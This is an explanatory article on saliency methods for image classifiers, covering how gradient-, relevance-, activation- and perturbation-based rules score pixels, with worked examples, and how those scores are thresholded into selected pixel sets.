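# Selecting the most salient pixels as features in image classifiers: methods, reliability and use in explanation frameworks

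## What it means to select pixels as features

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "ladybug" or "washbasin". Most current classifiers are neural networks with millions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why a photograph got its label. A common way to explain the label is to use a saliency method, which scores every pixel by how much it matters to the classifier's output. A user who keeps only the highest-scoring pixels has selected them as the features behind the label. Whether those pixels do explain the label depends on what "matters" means, and researchers use the word in at least four senses.

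### Classifiers, scores and gradients

Inside a computer a picture is a list of numbers, one brightness value per pixel, or three if the picture is in colour. A classifier is a function from this list, x, to a list of scores, one per class. The raw score for class c is its *logit*, written S_c(x). The *softmax* function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_j exp(S_j)

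The class with the highest probability becomes the label, and people often call that probability the classifier's confidence. A class's probability can rise while its logit stays the same, because the scores of other classes fall. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used logits when they synthesised pictures typical of a class.

The *gradient* of a logit is a list of slopes, one per input number. Each slope is the rate at which the logit changes when that number changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Neural network software computes all the slopes in one backward pass, so getting pixel scores from the gradient takes little computation. A *saliency map* is an array with one score per pixel, for one image and one class, whatever formula produced the scores.

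### Two meanings of saliency

The word "saliency" is older than its use for classifiers. Itti, Koch and Niebur (1998), in *A Model of Saliency-Based Visual Attention for Rapid Scene Analysis*, modelled how the eye picks out parts of a scene. Their program computes 42 maps of local contrast in intensity, colour and orientation, merges them into one map of how conspicuous each location is, and moves a simulated focus of attention from peak to peak. In one photograph, the focus goes first to an orange telephone box. Their map depends only on the picture, whereas a saliency map in the sense of Simonyan and colleagues also depends on the class and the classifier, so two classifiers can have quite different maps for the same photograph.

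*Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) compares the saliency maps of three families of network with eye-tracking records for pictures of birds, chest X-rays and faces. Convolutional networks, which build up their output from small local filters, had diffuse maps that correlated well with human gaze in general contexts. Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, had maps concentrated on fine detail. The comparison treats gaze as the ground truth, but gaze only records where people look. If a classifier relies on a watermark in the corner that no viewer looks at, a correct saliency map will match the eye-tracking data poorly. From here on, saliency refers to how much pixels matter to the model's output.

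### Selectors, masks and baselines

A formal definition of selection comes from Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, a paper about classifiers that receive only selected pixels. They write an image as a set of pairs, each holding a position and the value at that position:

x = {(1, x₁), (2, x₂), …, (d, x_d)}

A *feature selector* is a map M that sends every image x to a part of itself, M(x) ⊆ x. The definition does not require the part to be a good one, so a rule that always returns the top left corner is also a feature selector.

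Ordinary classifiers need a number at every position, so they cannot take a partial image as input. A *mask* m is an array with a 1 where the selector keeps the pixel and a 0 where it drops it, and a *baseline* b supplies values for the dropped positions. The classifier then receives m_i·x_i + (1 − m_i)·b_i at each position i. Suppose a picture has the four values 9, 0, 4 and 7, and the selector keeps the first two. The mask is (1, 1, 0, 0). With a black baseline, where every value is 0, the classifier's input is (9, 0, 0, 0); with a grey baseline of 5, it is (9, 0, 5, 5). In the black version, the second pixel has the same value as the two dropped pixels, so the filled-in picture doesn't show that it was kept, although the set M(x) does.

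Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, let the mask take any value between 0 and 1, so a pixel can be partly faded out. They tried an average colour, random noise and a blurred copy of the picture as replacements. The results depend on which replacement is used, sometimes heavily.

Selecting salient pixels means choosing a separate set for each image, whereas traditional feature selection picks one set of variables for a whole dataset. *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term "instancewise feature selection" to mark this difference. *DIWIFT* (2022), a paper on tabular data, represents selection as a matrix of zeros and ones, with a row for each instance and a column for each feature. Selecting one set for the whole dataset makes all the rows identical. That is reasonable for centred digits or aligned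 brain scans, where a given position shows roughly the same thing every time. In ordinary photographs, a dog may be anywhere, so a fixed set of positions will include it in some pictures and miss it in others. Chen and colleagues built an artificial dataset in which the value of the first feature determines whether the label depends on features 2 to 5 or features 6 to 9, so no small fixed set is right for every instance.

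A method may appear instancewise without being so. Fong and Vedaldi point out that for a linear classifier, whose logit is a weighted sum of the pixels, the gradient is just the list of weights, which is the same for every image. Selecting the pixels with the largest gradients therefore always returns the same positions. Multiplying each weight by the pixel's value makes the selection depend on the image.

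### Four claims about a selected pixel

A person who points at a selected pixel and says that it matters may be making any of four claims.

The pixel may be *influential*, meaning that a small change to it moves the class score. For example, brightening one pixel on a ladybug's shell by a single shade raises the "ladybug" logit. Simonyan and colleagues ranked pixels by this kind of influence, which is the claim that a gradient supports most directly.

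A selected pixel may belong to a *sufficient* set, meaning that the label stays the same when the pixels in the set are kept and all others are set to the baseline. For example, the label is still "ladybug" when everything except a patch of red shell is blacked out. Sufficiency is a property of the set, and a single pixel may contribute nothing without the others. It also depends on what is to be preserved. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, require only that the label stay the same. In one of their examples, ResNet50's confidence in "washbasin" is 0.6 for the full photograph and 0.04 for the sufficient set. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) uses a stricter criterion, under which the average output must stay within a tolerance ε of the original output when the dropped features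 are drawn at random from a reference distribution.

A pixel may belong to a *necessary* set, meaning that replacing the selected pixels with the baseline, while leaving the rest of the image unchanged, changes the label. In Kelly and Chockler's example, ResNet50 labels a photograph of a colobus monkey "guenon", another monkey, once they mask a region around the muzzle. In propositional logic, x is necessary for y exactly when y is sufficient for x. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) notes that no such relation holds between causes and effects, so necessity and sufficiency each need their own evidence.

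Finally, a pixel may be *informative* if its value carries information about the true class, regardless of how the classifier uses it. A patch of spotted red is informative if most photographs that contain it are of ladybugs. Wäldchen and colleagues measure this by *precision*, the probability that a random image containing the selected part has the same class as the image the part was taken from. Chen and colleagues maximise information about the classifier's output rather than the true class. *Instance-wise Causal Feature Selection for Model Interpretation* (2021) argues that information about the output does not necessarily reflect causal influence on it.

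The four claims come apart in very small examples. Take a picture with two pixels, one on the wing of a moth and one on the wall behind it. The lamp is dim (2) or bright (4), and a coin toss decides which. The wall pixel shows the lamp level. The wing pixel shows the lamp level plus 1 if the moth is pale and minus 1 if it is dark. A wing value of 3 could come from a pale moth in dim light or a dark moth in bright light, so no rule that looks at the wing alone is always right. A classifier that computes wing minus wall, and outputs "pale" when the result is positive, never errs. Now photograph a dark moth in dim light. The wing is 1, the wall is 2, the score is −1 and the label is "dark". With a black baseline of 0:

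| Claim | Wing pixel | Wall pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Influential | yes (slope +1) | yes (slope −1) |
| Sufficient by itself | no (score becomes +1) | yes (score becomes −2) |
| Necessary by itself | no (score becomes −2) | yes (score becomes +1) |
| Informative about the moth | yes (a wing value of 1 occurs only with dark moths) | no (a wall value of 2 is equally common with both) |

The wall pixel passes all three tests that involve the classifier but carries no information about the moth, while the wing pixel carries complete information and fails two of the three. Replacing the black baseline with the average value, 3, swaps the two pixels' results for sufficiency and necessity.

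The arithmetic follows an example in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), where a linear model with weights 1 and −1 cancels noise in the same way. Statisticians call a feature like the wall pixel a *suppressor variable* because it has no association with the target, yet a model predicts better with it. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, argue that a method should count a feature as important only if it is associated with the target, so selecting the wall pixel would be an error. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, name lighting, weather and objects that block the view as likely suppressors in real photographs. They hold that the usual purposes of explanation, from checking a diagnostic model against a radiologist's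 knowledge to finding new hypotheses, all require selected features to be associated with the target. The argument is strong for scientific discovery but weaker for debugging. If someone repaints the wall, the classifier will start to mislabel moths, and a selection that left out the wall would not have revealed that risk.

Pixels can also be sufficient or necessary without having influence. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* describes *saturation*, in which part of a network has reached a ceiling and no longer responds to its inputs. Suppose the score is the sum of two pixels, capped at 1, the label is "yes" when the score is above one half, and both pixels have the value 1. Dimming either pixel slightly doesn't change the score, so both slopes are zero and neither pixel has influence. Yet each pixel is sufficient by itself, and the pair is necessary although neither pixel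 is necessary alone. A photograph with two ladybugs may well behave like this, in which case a selection showing one ladybug would be sufficient, but hiding that ladybug would not change the label.

Two features can also be informative together when neither is informative alone. Chen and colleagues include a dataset in which the class depends on the product of two features, each of which is statistically independent of the class on its own.

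In real classifiers, a sufficient set of pixels may not stay sufficient when more pixels are added. Kelly and Chockler found a small set of pixels sufficient for "ladybug" in a photograph that ResNet50 also labels "ladybug" when given the full image. Adding at most 20 more pixels from the same photograph changed the label to "eft", a young newt. Across their models and datasets, sufficient sets averaged about 4% of the image, while sets that were also necessary and restored the original confidence averaged about 53%. The number of pixels selected can therefore differ more than tenfold depending on whether they must only be sufficient or also meet these other conditions.

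### From heat map to set

People usually display a saliency map as a heat map, with strong colours for high scores. Selecting a set of pixels replaces each score with a yes or a no, which is why *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes selections as coarse attributions. Suppose four pixels score 0.91, 0.90, 0.89 and 0.10 and the rule keeps the top two. The third pixel is excluded even though it scores only 0.01 less than the second. Scores of 0.91, 0.90, 0.02 and 0.01 would produce the same set, and the set alone doesn't show which scores produced it or how the selected pixels ranked. Some information is often lost before the selection. Simonyan and colleagues take the absolute value of the gradient and then the largest of the three colour channels, so a pixel whose brightening would lower the class score can rank as high as one whose brightening would raise it.

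Selecting a set of pixels also makes it possible to test sufficiency and necessity, which are claims about sets, whereas each saliency score applies to a single pixel. Once the set is chosen, anyone can test these claims by replacing pixels inside or outside it with baseline values and running the classifier.

Selected pixels are then used in one of three ways. The most familiar is to show them to a person, who judges from the highlighted region whether the classifier relied on something sensible. How the saliency map looks affects that judgement, and *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) studies how design choices change how people assess whether a map captures an object.

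Selected pixels can also serve as input to a second model. Chen and colleagues set the unselected entries to zero and train a second network to reproduce the original classifier's output from what remains. In *From Pixels to Perception* (2025), the prediction itself is based on a sparse set of pixels chosen for each image. High accuracy does not mean that the selected pixels are informative. Wäldchen and colleagues imagine pictures of boats and islands in which sea and sky are equally common in both classes. If a selector passes on sea for every boat and sky for every island, the second model can label every picture correctly, even though those pixels carry no information about the class in the original pictures.

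The last use of selected pixels is to start a search. Simonyan and colleagues took the top 5% of pixels by saliency as a first guess at the object, then used a segmentation algorithm to extend that region outwards by colour. Kelly and Chockler add pixels to a blank image in rank order, testing the classifier as they go, until it returns the original label. This kind of search needs a ranking, not just a set of pixels, but it can work with a mediocre one because the classifier checks each candidate, so a poor order mostly adds extra pixels to the result.

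## How saliency methods score pixels

Every selection of pixels starts from scores, which are computed with a scoring rule. Some rules use gradients inside the network, and others pass the class score backwards through its layers. A third group uses only the classifier's outputs and measures how they change when parts of the image are removed. Because the rules measure different things, the top pixel under one may not rank highly under another. The computation they require is easiest to count in passes. A *forward pass* runs the network from image to class scores, and a *backward pass* runs from one class score back towards the pixels.

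### Gradients

The case for the plain gradient starts from a linear classifier, S_c(x) = w·x + b, where the size of a weight shows how much its pixel matters. Deep networks are not linear. Simonyan and colleagues therefore replace the network, close to the given image x₀, with its first-order Taylor approximation:

S_c(x) ≈ w·x + b, where w = ∂S_c/∂x at x₀

A large entry in w marks a pixel where a small change moves the score a lot. Computing w takes one forward and one backward pass and requires a network that software can differentiate.

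Backward passes can differ in how they treat *rectified linear units*, or ReLUs, which output max(0, z) for an input z. In the plain gradient, a slope passes through a ReLU unchanged if the unit's input was positive and becomes 0 otherwise. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* gives an example with four units whose inputs are 1, 0, −1 and −10. Slopes of 0.4, 1.1, −0.5 and −0.1 arrive from the layer above, and the units pass on 0.4, 0, 0 and 0. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, instead keep every positive value from above, whatever the unit's input was, and set negative values to 0. The same four units then pass on 0.4, 1.1, 0 and 0. This small change to the backward step can produce a different map from the same network and picture.

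Raw gradient maps look noisy, with high scores scattered over the background. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, offer an explanation. They added noise to a photograph in tiny steps, too faint for a person to see, and followed the slopes for one pixel. The slopes changed sharply although the network classified every version correctly. Their remedy is to average the gradient maps M_c of n noisy copies:

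SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σ M_c(x + noise), with noise drawn from N(0, σ²)

Smilkov and colleagues recommend a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies, so one map requires about 50 forward and 50 backward passes. Judging by eye, they found the averaged maps consistently more coherent than the raw ones across 200 randomly chosen images. They allow that the scattered pixels in a raw map might be central to the decision, so an averaged map that is easier to read is not necessarily more accurate.

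*Gradient times input* multiplies the gradient at each pixel by the pixel's value. In a linear model y = Σ w_i x_i, the product w_i x_i is the amount pixel i adds to y, so the score measures the pixel's contribution, whereas the gradient alone measures sensitivity. The method still needs only one forward and one backward pass. Smilkov and colleagues point out two side effects. If the image format codes black as 0, black pixels always score 0, so the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, however much the classifier depends on it. A sharp edge in the photograph can also produce a sharp edge in the map even where the gradient has none.

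Neither rule copes with saturation, the ceiling effect described earlier. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-pixel example:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. If x = 2 and the baseline is 0, the pixel is responsible for the whole rise from f(0) = 0 to f(2) = 1. But the slope at 2 is 0, so the gradient and gradient times input both score the pixel 0. SmoothGrad barely helps. With σ at 20% of the range from 0 to 2, only about 0.6% of noisy copies land on the sloping part, so the average slope is roughly 0.006.

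*Integrated Gradients*, the rule that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, adds up slopes along the straight line from a baseline image x′ to the actual image x:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

In the example, the line runs through the points 2α. The slope is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so the integral is ½, and multiplying by x − x′ = 2 gives a score of 1. Software approximates the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points. Here, five points give a score of 0.8, and 25 give 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral. Each point requires a forward and a backward pass.

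The scores must add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the model's outputs for the image and the baseline. This property is known as *completeness*, and a user can check it by summing the scores. How the difference is divided among the pixels depends on the baseline. Any pixel that equals its baseline value gets 0, so with the usual black baseline, the black ball's pixels again score 0.

Completeness doesn't determine how to divide the total among the inputs. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁ because x₁ is the smaller value all along the path from the baseline to the input. A method that switches the inputs on one at a time and averages over both possible orders gives each input ½. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective.

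Saliency scores can be positive or negative. On a network that grades diabetic eye disease, Integrated Gradients gave positive scores to the rims of lesions and negative scores to their interiors. Selecting only the pixels with the highest signed scores would therefore pick out the rims and miss the interiors.

### Relevance passed backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the class score itself and hands it down through the network until it reaches the pixels. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, define it by a conservation law: the relevance in each layer should add up to the same total, the classifier's output f(x). Many rules satisfy that law. Their basic one splits the relevance R_j of a neuron among its inputs in proportion to what each input contributed:

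R_{i←j} = (z_ij / z_j) × R_j, where z_ij = x_i w_ij and z_j = Σ_i z_ij + b_j

An input that feeds several neurons adds up the shares it gets from all of them.

Suppose a neuron has relevance 6, its two inputs contribute 4 and −1, and its bias b_j is 1. Then z_j is 4, the inputs receive 6 and −1.5, and the bias receives the remaining 1.5. The inputs together receive only 4.5 of the 6, so the basic rule conserves relevance only approximately when the network has biases. The negative share means that the second input lowered the neuron's output.

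The rule becomes erratic when contributions nearly cancel. With inputs of 4 and −3.99 and no bias, z_j is 0.01, and a relevance of 6 turns into 2,400 and −2,394. Bach and colleagues offer two repairs. One adds a small constant ε to the size of the denominator, which caps the shares but absorbs some relevance. The other, the *αβ-rule*, normalises positive and negative contributions separately and weights the two groups by α and β. (They require α + β = 1. Later papers put a minus sign in front of β and require α − β = 1, which describes the same family.)

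Without these repairs, the basic rule gives exactly the same scores as gradient times input in a network of ReLUs. If neuron j is switched on and has relevance x_j × ∂f/∂x_j, then x_j = z_j, the z_j in the denominator cancels, and input i receives x_i × ∂f/∂x_i. For the saturated function above, the basic rule gives the pixel a score of 0, because the constant 1 acts as a bias and absorbs all the relevance. Bach and colleagues allow the bias's share to be redistributed to the inputs, which gives the pixel a score of 1.

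LRP takes one forward pass and one modified backward pass. It needs deeper access to the network than the gradient does, because the software must read the weights and activations of every layer and apply a rule for each type of layer. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that this reliance on the network's internals can make the scores depend on how a function is implemented. They built two small networks that compute the same function, and LRP scored the inputs differently in each. They consider this a defect, but a researcher who wants to know how relevance flows through one particular network may not mind.

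### Activation maps

Convolutional networks keep a rough spatial layout until late in the computation. Their last convolutional layer holds a stack of small grids called *feature maps*, and each responds to some visual pattern. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, score positions on this grid instead of pixels. They first give each feature map A^k a weight, the average slope of the class logit y^c over the map's Z cells:

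α_k = (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j ∂y^c/∂A^k_ij

Then they add the weighted maps and set negative totals to zero:

Grad-CAM = max(0, Σ_k α_k A^k)

Suppose one feature map responds to fur and has a weight of 0.5 for the class "dog", and another responds to grass and has a weight of −0.2. A cell with activations of 4 for fur and 1 for grass scores 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. A cell with activations of 0 and 5 totals −1. Selvaraju and colleagues set negative totals to 0 because such cells probably belong to other classes. The maps located objects less well without this step.

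The resulting map is coarse because the grid is coarse. In VGG-16, a widely used convolutional network, the last grid has 14 × 14 cells for a 224 × 224 pixel image, so each cell covers a block of 256 pixels. Software then smoothly enlarges the grid to the size of the image. Any ranking of pixels within a block comes from that enlargement and contains no information about the classifier. An earlier layer has a finer grid, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from earlier layers distinguish classes much less well.

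Grad-CAM is attractive mainly because it can distinguish classes. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, its map for "tiger cat" covers only the cat, while maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient, look nearly identical for both animals. Selvaraju and colleagues also multiply the two maps to get fine detail within the region Grad-CAM highlights. Grad-CAM needs one forward pass, a backward pass that stops at the chosen layer, and access to that layer.

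### Covering parts of the picture

Zeiler and Fergus also introduced the simplest rule that needs no access to the network's internals. They slid a grey square over the photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. A drop in probability means the square is hiding something that matters to the classification. When the square covered the face of a pomeranian, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped and the top label became "tennis ball", because the picture also contained a ball. A strong response inside the network does not prove influence on the label. In a picture of a car, the strongest feature map responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the class probability depended most on the wheel.

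This rule, known as *occlusion*, requires one forward pass per position. Moving a 16-pixel square across a 224-pixel image in steps of its own width takes 196 passes, and overlapping steps take more. With a grey baseline, the score roughly measures whether a patch is necessary. It fails when the image contains redundant evidence. In the earlier example of two ladybugs, either one is enough for the label, so both score 0.

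Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, cover many places at once. As Covert and colleagues describe the procedure, the software draws a coarse grid of zeros and ones at random, enlarges it to the size of the image and shifts it by a random amount. It repeats this for a large number of masks M, runs the classifier on every masked picture, and averages the masks weighted by the class score:

a_i = E[f(x ⊙ M) × M_i] / E[M_i]

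Here x ⊙ M is the image multiplied by the mask, pixel by pixel. If we ignore the soft edges that the enlargement creates, a_i is the average class score over all masks that keep pixel i.

A picture with only two parts shows how the rules differ. Suppose the score for "dog" is 0.9 with the head and the lawn both visible, 0.7 with only the head, and 0.1 with only the lawn or with neither. Occlusion subtracts the score with a part missing from the score for the full picture, which gives 0.8 for the head and 0.2 for the lawn. RISE averages the scores over the masks that leave a part visible. If the four masks are equally likely, the head gets 0.8, the average of 0.9 and 0.7, and the lawn gets 0.5, the average of 0.9 and 0.1. The lawn's score is only slightly above 0.45, the average over all masks, which is what a part with no effect would get. RISE scores are therefore useful for ranking parts,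 but a score of zero does not mean that a part has no effect.

RISE does find the two ladybugs, since some masks hide one and the classifier can still assign the label from the other. Its drawback is that the number of possible masks grows exponentially with the number of regions. In *SALVAGE*, Naouar, Raum and colleagues (2025) describe their RISE maps as highly noisy, although the method scored well in their numerical tests.

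### Surrogates on superpixels

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, scores pixels by fitting a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the classifier near one image. It first divides the image into superpixels, which are groups of adjacent, similar pixels. It then makes copies of the image with randomly chosen superpixels blanked out, runs the classifier on each copy, and fits a linear model that predicts the class score based on which superpixels are present. The fit gives more weight to copies closer to the original. Each pixel's score is the coefficient of its superpixel.

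SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), replaces LIME's free choice of weights with a principle from game theory. The *Shapley value* of a superpixel is the average change in the class score when it joins a set S of others already present:

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (|N| − |S| − 1)! / |N|!] × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

N is the set of all superpixels, v(S) is the class score with only the superpixels in S visible, and the sum runs over every S that excludes i. In the dog picture, the head adds 0.6 when it is revealed first and 0.8 when the lawn is already visible, so its value is the average, 0.7. The lawn adds 0 when it is revealed first and 0.2 when the head is already visible, so its value is 0.1. The two values add up to 0.8, the difference between the scores of the full and blank pictures. Integrated Gradients has the same completeness property. A superpixel that never changes the score gets a value of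 0.

The formula runs over every subset, so superpixels are needed to reduce the number of features. Even 80 superpixels have about 10²⁴ subsets, so *KernelSHAP*, the usual approximation, samples subsets and fits a linear model, weighted so that its coefficients estimate the Shapley values. Scoring single pixels would take far more computation. Sundararajan and colleagues calculate that a 100 × 100 pixel image requires 10,000 calls to the network for just one order of switching pixels on. They add that some of the half-blank images may be very different from anything in the training data, and they speculate that this could distort the scores. Occlusion and RISE have the same weakness.

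### What each rule needs

The table sets access and cost beside the score that each rule gives the saturated pixel, with 0 as the baseline or replacement value.

| Rule | Access to the network | Passes for one image | Saturated pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | slopes | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0 |
| Gradient times input | slopes | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | slopes | about 50 of each | 0.006 |
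| Integrated Gradients | slopes | 20 to 300 of each | 1 |
| LRP, basic rule | weights and activations of all layers | 1 forward, 1 modified backward | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | activations and slopes of one layer | 1 forward, part of 1 backward | no feature maps |
| Occlusion | outputs only | 1 forward per position | 1 |
| RISE | outputs only | 1 forward per mask | 1 |
| LIME, KernelSHAP | outputs only | 1 forward per sampled copy | 1 |

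The rules that give a score of 1 all compare the image with a version without the pixel. The others use only the image itself or images very close to it, where this function is flat.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026), which compares scoring rules on the vision transformer ViT-B/16, reports the time per image on one graphics processor. The plain gradient took 0.02 seconds, SmoothGrad with 50 copies took 1.12, and KernelSHAP with 80 superpixels and 2,208 sampled copies took 6.71. At these rates, a million photographs would take about six hours with the plain gradient and about eleven weeks with KernelSHAP.

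### Rules for vision transformers

Papers from 2025 and 2026 that propose new scoring rules use the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients mainly as baselines. One reason is the move from convolutional networks to vision transformers, which mix information between image patches through *attention*, a table of weights for how much each patch draws on every other. The patch boundaries leave a visible grid in gradient maps. Attention weights can also serve as scores, and attention rollout multiplies them across layers to trace the flow of information. However, Naouar and colleagues note that attention produces the same map for every class and often gives high weight to uninformative background.

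Several current rules adapt LRP to attention. Chefer and colleagues combined relevance with gradients in 2021, and AttnLRP, from 2024, adds rules for the softmax inside the attention step. Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, start from the gradient instead. They observe that most layers of a transformer multiply their input by something that itself depends on the input, such as the attention table. The slope of such a layer has two parts:

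slope = the multiplier + (the change in the multiplier) × the input

The simplest case is F(x) = x · x, where the first x acts as a multiplier on the input, the second x. At x = 3 the slope is 6, of which 3 is the multiplier and 3 comes from the multiplier changing with x. Multiplying the input by the multiplier gives 9, the actual output, while multiplying it by the slope gives 18. DAVE keeps the multiplier and discards the part of the slope that comes from its change, which Wróbel and colleagues say causes much of the instability in gradient maps.

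The grid remains after this step. To remove it, DAVE rotates the image by up to 20 degrees either way, adds a little noise, computes the map and rotates it back. Scores that belong to the object stay on it, but the grid is fixed to the frame, so averaging the maps blurs it away. DAVE then multiplies the average by the input, as the older rule does. Wróbel and colleagues use 50 samples and saw no gain from more, so the method needs about as much computation as SmoothGrad.

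One test measured how often the highest-scoring location lay on the labelled object. For the transformer DeiT-III, DAVE reached 66%, AttnLRP 54%, and three gradient rules between 30% and 32%. On the older ViT-B, DAVE led AttnLRP by less than two percentage points, and Chefer's rule placed a larger share of its total score inside the object's box. These figures measure agreement with human labels. Like eye-tracking records, those labels may not match what the classifier relied on.

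*Playing the Network Backward* gives gradients and LRP a common mathematical form. It treats the backward pass as a game in which two players move from the output neuron towards the pixels. The turn passes to the other player only when a move follows a negative weight. A pixel's score is the weighted total of paths that reach it on one player's turn, minus the total for paths that reach it on the other's. This difference equals the gradient if the sizes of the weights determine the route, and the score from LRP's αβ-rule if the players favour routes in proportion to the contributions along them. The proofs cover ReLU networks and extend to transformers if attention and a few other input-dependent quantities are fixed at their values for the given image.

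The game's temperature setting controls how strongly the players prefer the best route, and lower temperatures concentrate the score on fewer patches. With tuned settings, the new rule placed 71% of its score on the object in ViT-B/16, compared with 64% for the best existing rules, but the LRP rules did better on a test of how fast the class score falls as the top pixels are replaced. AttnLRP took 0.10 seconds per image in the same comparison, which fits a single modified backward pass much better than a rule whose computation grows with the number of steps, as Wróbel and colleagues classify it.

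Some work on rules that need only the classifier's outputs aims to reduce the computation per image. Naouar and colleagues train a second network, the *explainer*, to produce Shapley values for all patches in one pass. During training, the explainer gives each patch two numbers, φ⁺ for when it is visible and φ⁻ for when it is hidden. The program masks a random set of patches, adds φ⁺ for the visible patches to φ⁻ for the hidden ones, and converts the total into a probability with the softmax function. It adjusts the explainer until this probability matches the classifier's output for the masked image. Each patch's score is φ⁺ − φ⁻. An earlier method, ViT-Shapley, fits the values directly by least squares, which Naouar and colleagues consider poorly suited to probabilities.

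Salvage also uses the explainer's current scores as sampling weights when drawing masks, because random masks tend to produce either very confident or very uncertain predictions, with too few examples of the rarer kind. For example, if three patches have scores of 0, 1 and 3, their chances of being picked first are 0, 0.25 and 0.75. Salvage shows only the picked patches in half of the masks and hides them in the other half. In removal tests on four datasets, the resulting scores beat those from ten other methods, including RISE, Grad-CAM and Chefer's version of LRP.

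This saving requires training a separate explainer for each classifier on a set of images, and the scores apply to whole patches. Naouar and colleagues also fine-tuned the classifier on masked images for 50 epochs, so the scores describe a model trained to handle missing patches, which an off-the-shelf classifier may not do well. The explainer only approximates the classifier, so its scores may not match the classifier's behavior, especially on images unlike the training set. This mismatch cannot occur with a rule computed from the classifier itself.

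## How scores become a chosen set of pixels

For a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, a gradient rule produces 150,528 scores, one for each colour channel of each pixel. Turning these scores into a list of pixel positions involves choices about colour, sign, resolution and cut-off, each of which can change which pixels are selected.

### Colour and sign

A saliency method has to combine each pixel's three colour scores into one. Simonyan and colleagues, as described earlier, keep the largest absolute value. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, average the three channels instead. Suppose one pixel has channel scores of 0.6, −0.5 and 0.1, and another has 0.3 in every channel. Taking the largest absolute value gives them 0.6 and 0.3, while averaging gives them 0.07 and 0.3, which reverses their order. The average measures the effect of brightening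 all three channels together, so it misses a classifier's reaction to a shift from green to red at constant brightness, because the two slopes cancel.

The sign of a score matters again when pixels are ranked. Ranking by absolute value suits the claim that a pixel is influential, since a change in either direction counts, but it is poorly suited to showing that a set of pixels is sufficient for a class. If three pixels contribute 3, −4 and 2 to a class score, the top two by absolute value add up to −1, while the top two by signed value add up to 5. *What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) shows that signed ranking is optimal for simple models whose output rises with a weighted sum of the inputs. If each pixel's score is its weight times its difference from the average value, no other set of k pixels gives a higher output than the top k.

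In Grad-CAM, both the slopes that set the weights and the total for each cell can be positive or negative. Selvaraju and colleagues tried changing how each sign is handled and measured the localisation error, which is the share of photographs in which the predicted label is wrong or the box drawn from the map misses the object. The standard method, which sets negative totals to zero, had an error of 59.7%. Keeping the negative totals raised it to 75.0%. Taking the absolute value of every slope lowered it slightly, to 58.2%, although the maps looked a bit worse. Most of the test photographs contain only one of the classes, so a map that highlights cats and dogs alike would hardly increase the error.

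### Enlarging and cutting

Grad-CAM usually enlarges its 14 × 14 grid by bilinear interpolation, which blends the values of the four nearest cells. If one cell is active and its neighbours are zero, its score falls to zero over 16 pixels in each direction. A threshold of 15% of the maximum then keeps nearly 600 pixels, more than twice the 256 that the cell covers, while a threshold of half the maximum keeps fewer than 200. The coarse grid is worst for thin objects. When Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps as seeds for a segmentation network, the network missed the bicycles in one photograph, and they suspect the maps' low resolution was the cause.

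Three rules are commonly used to select pixels from a saliency map. Top-k selection keeps a fixed number of pixels. A quantile cut keeps a fixed share, which is the same as top-k selection with k proportional to image size. The third rule keeps every pixel whose score is at least a set fraction of the maximum, so the number of pixels depends on the map. The table applies some published settings to a 224 × 224 image (50,176 pixels).

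| Setting | Rule | Pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Simonyan and colleagues, foreground seed | above the 95% quantile | 2,509 |
| Simonyan and colleagues, background seed | below the 30% quantile | 15,053 |
| Selvaraju and colleagues, object box | at least 15% of the maximum | varies |
| Kim and colleagues, comparison with a known answer | as many as the object has | varies |

The two quantiles in the first rows leave 65% of the image in neither group. The seeds only supply typical colours of the object and its surroundings for the segmentation step described earlier, after which Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest connected piece. They did not rely on the threshold alone because a saliency map may pick out only the most distinctive part of an object, such as a dog's head. They therefore treat the top 5% as a sample of the object's pixels rather than the whole object.

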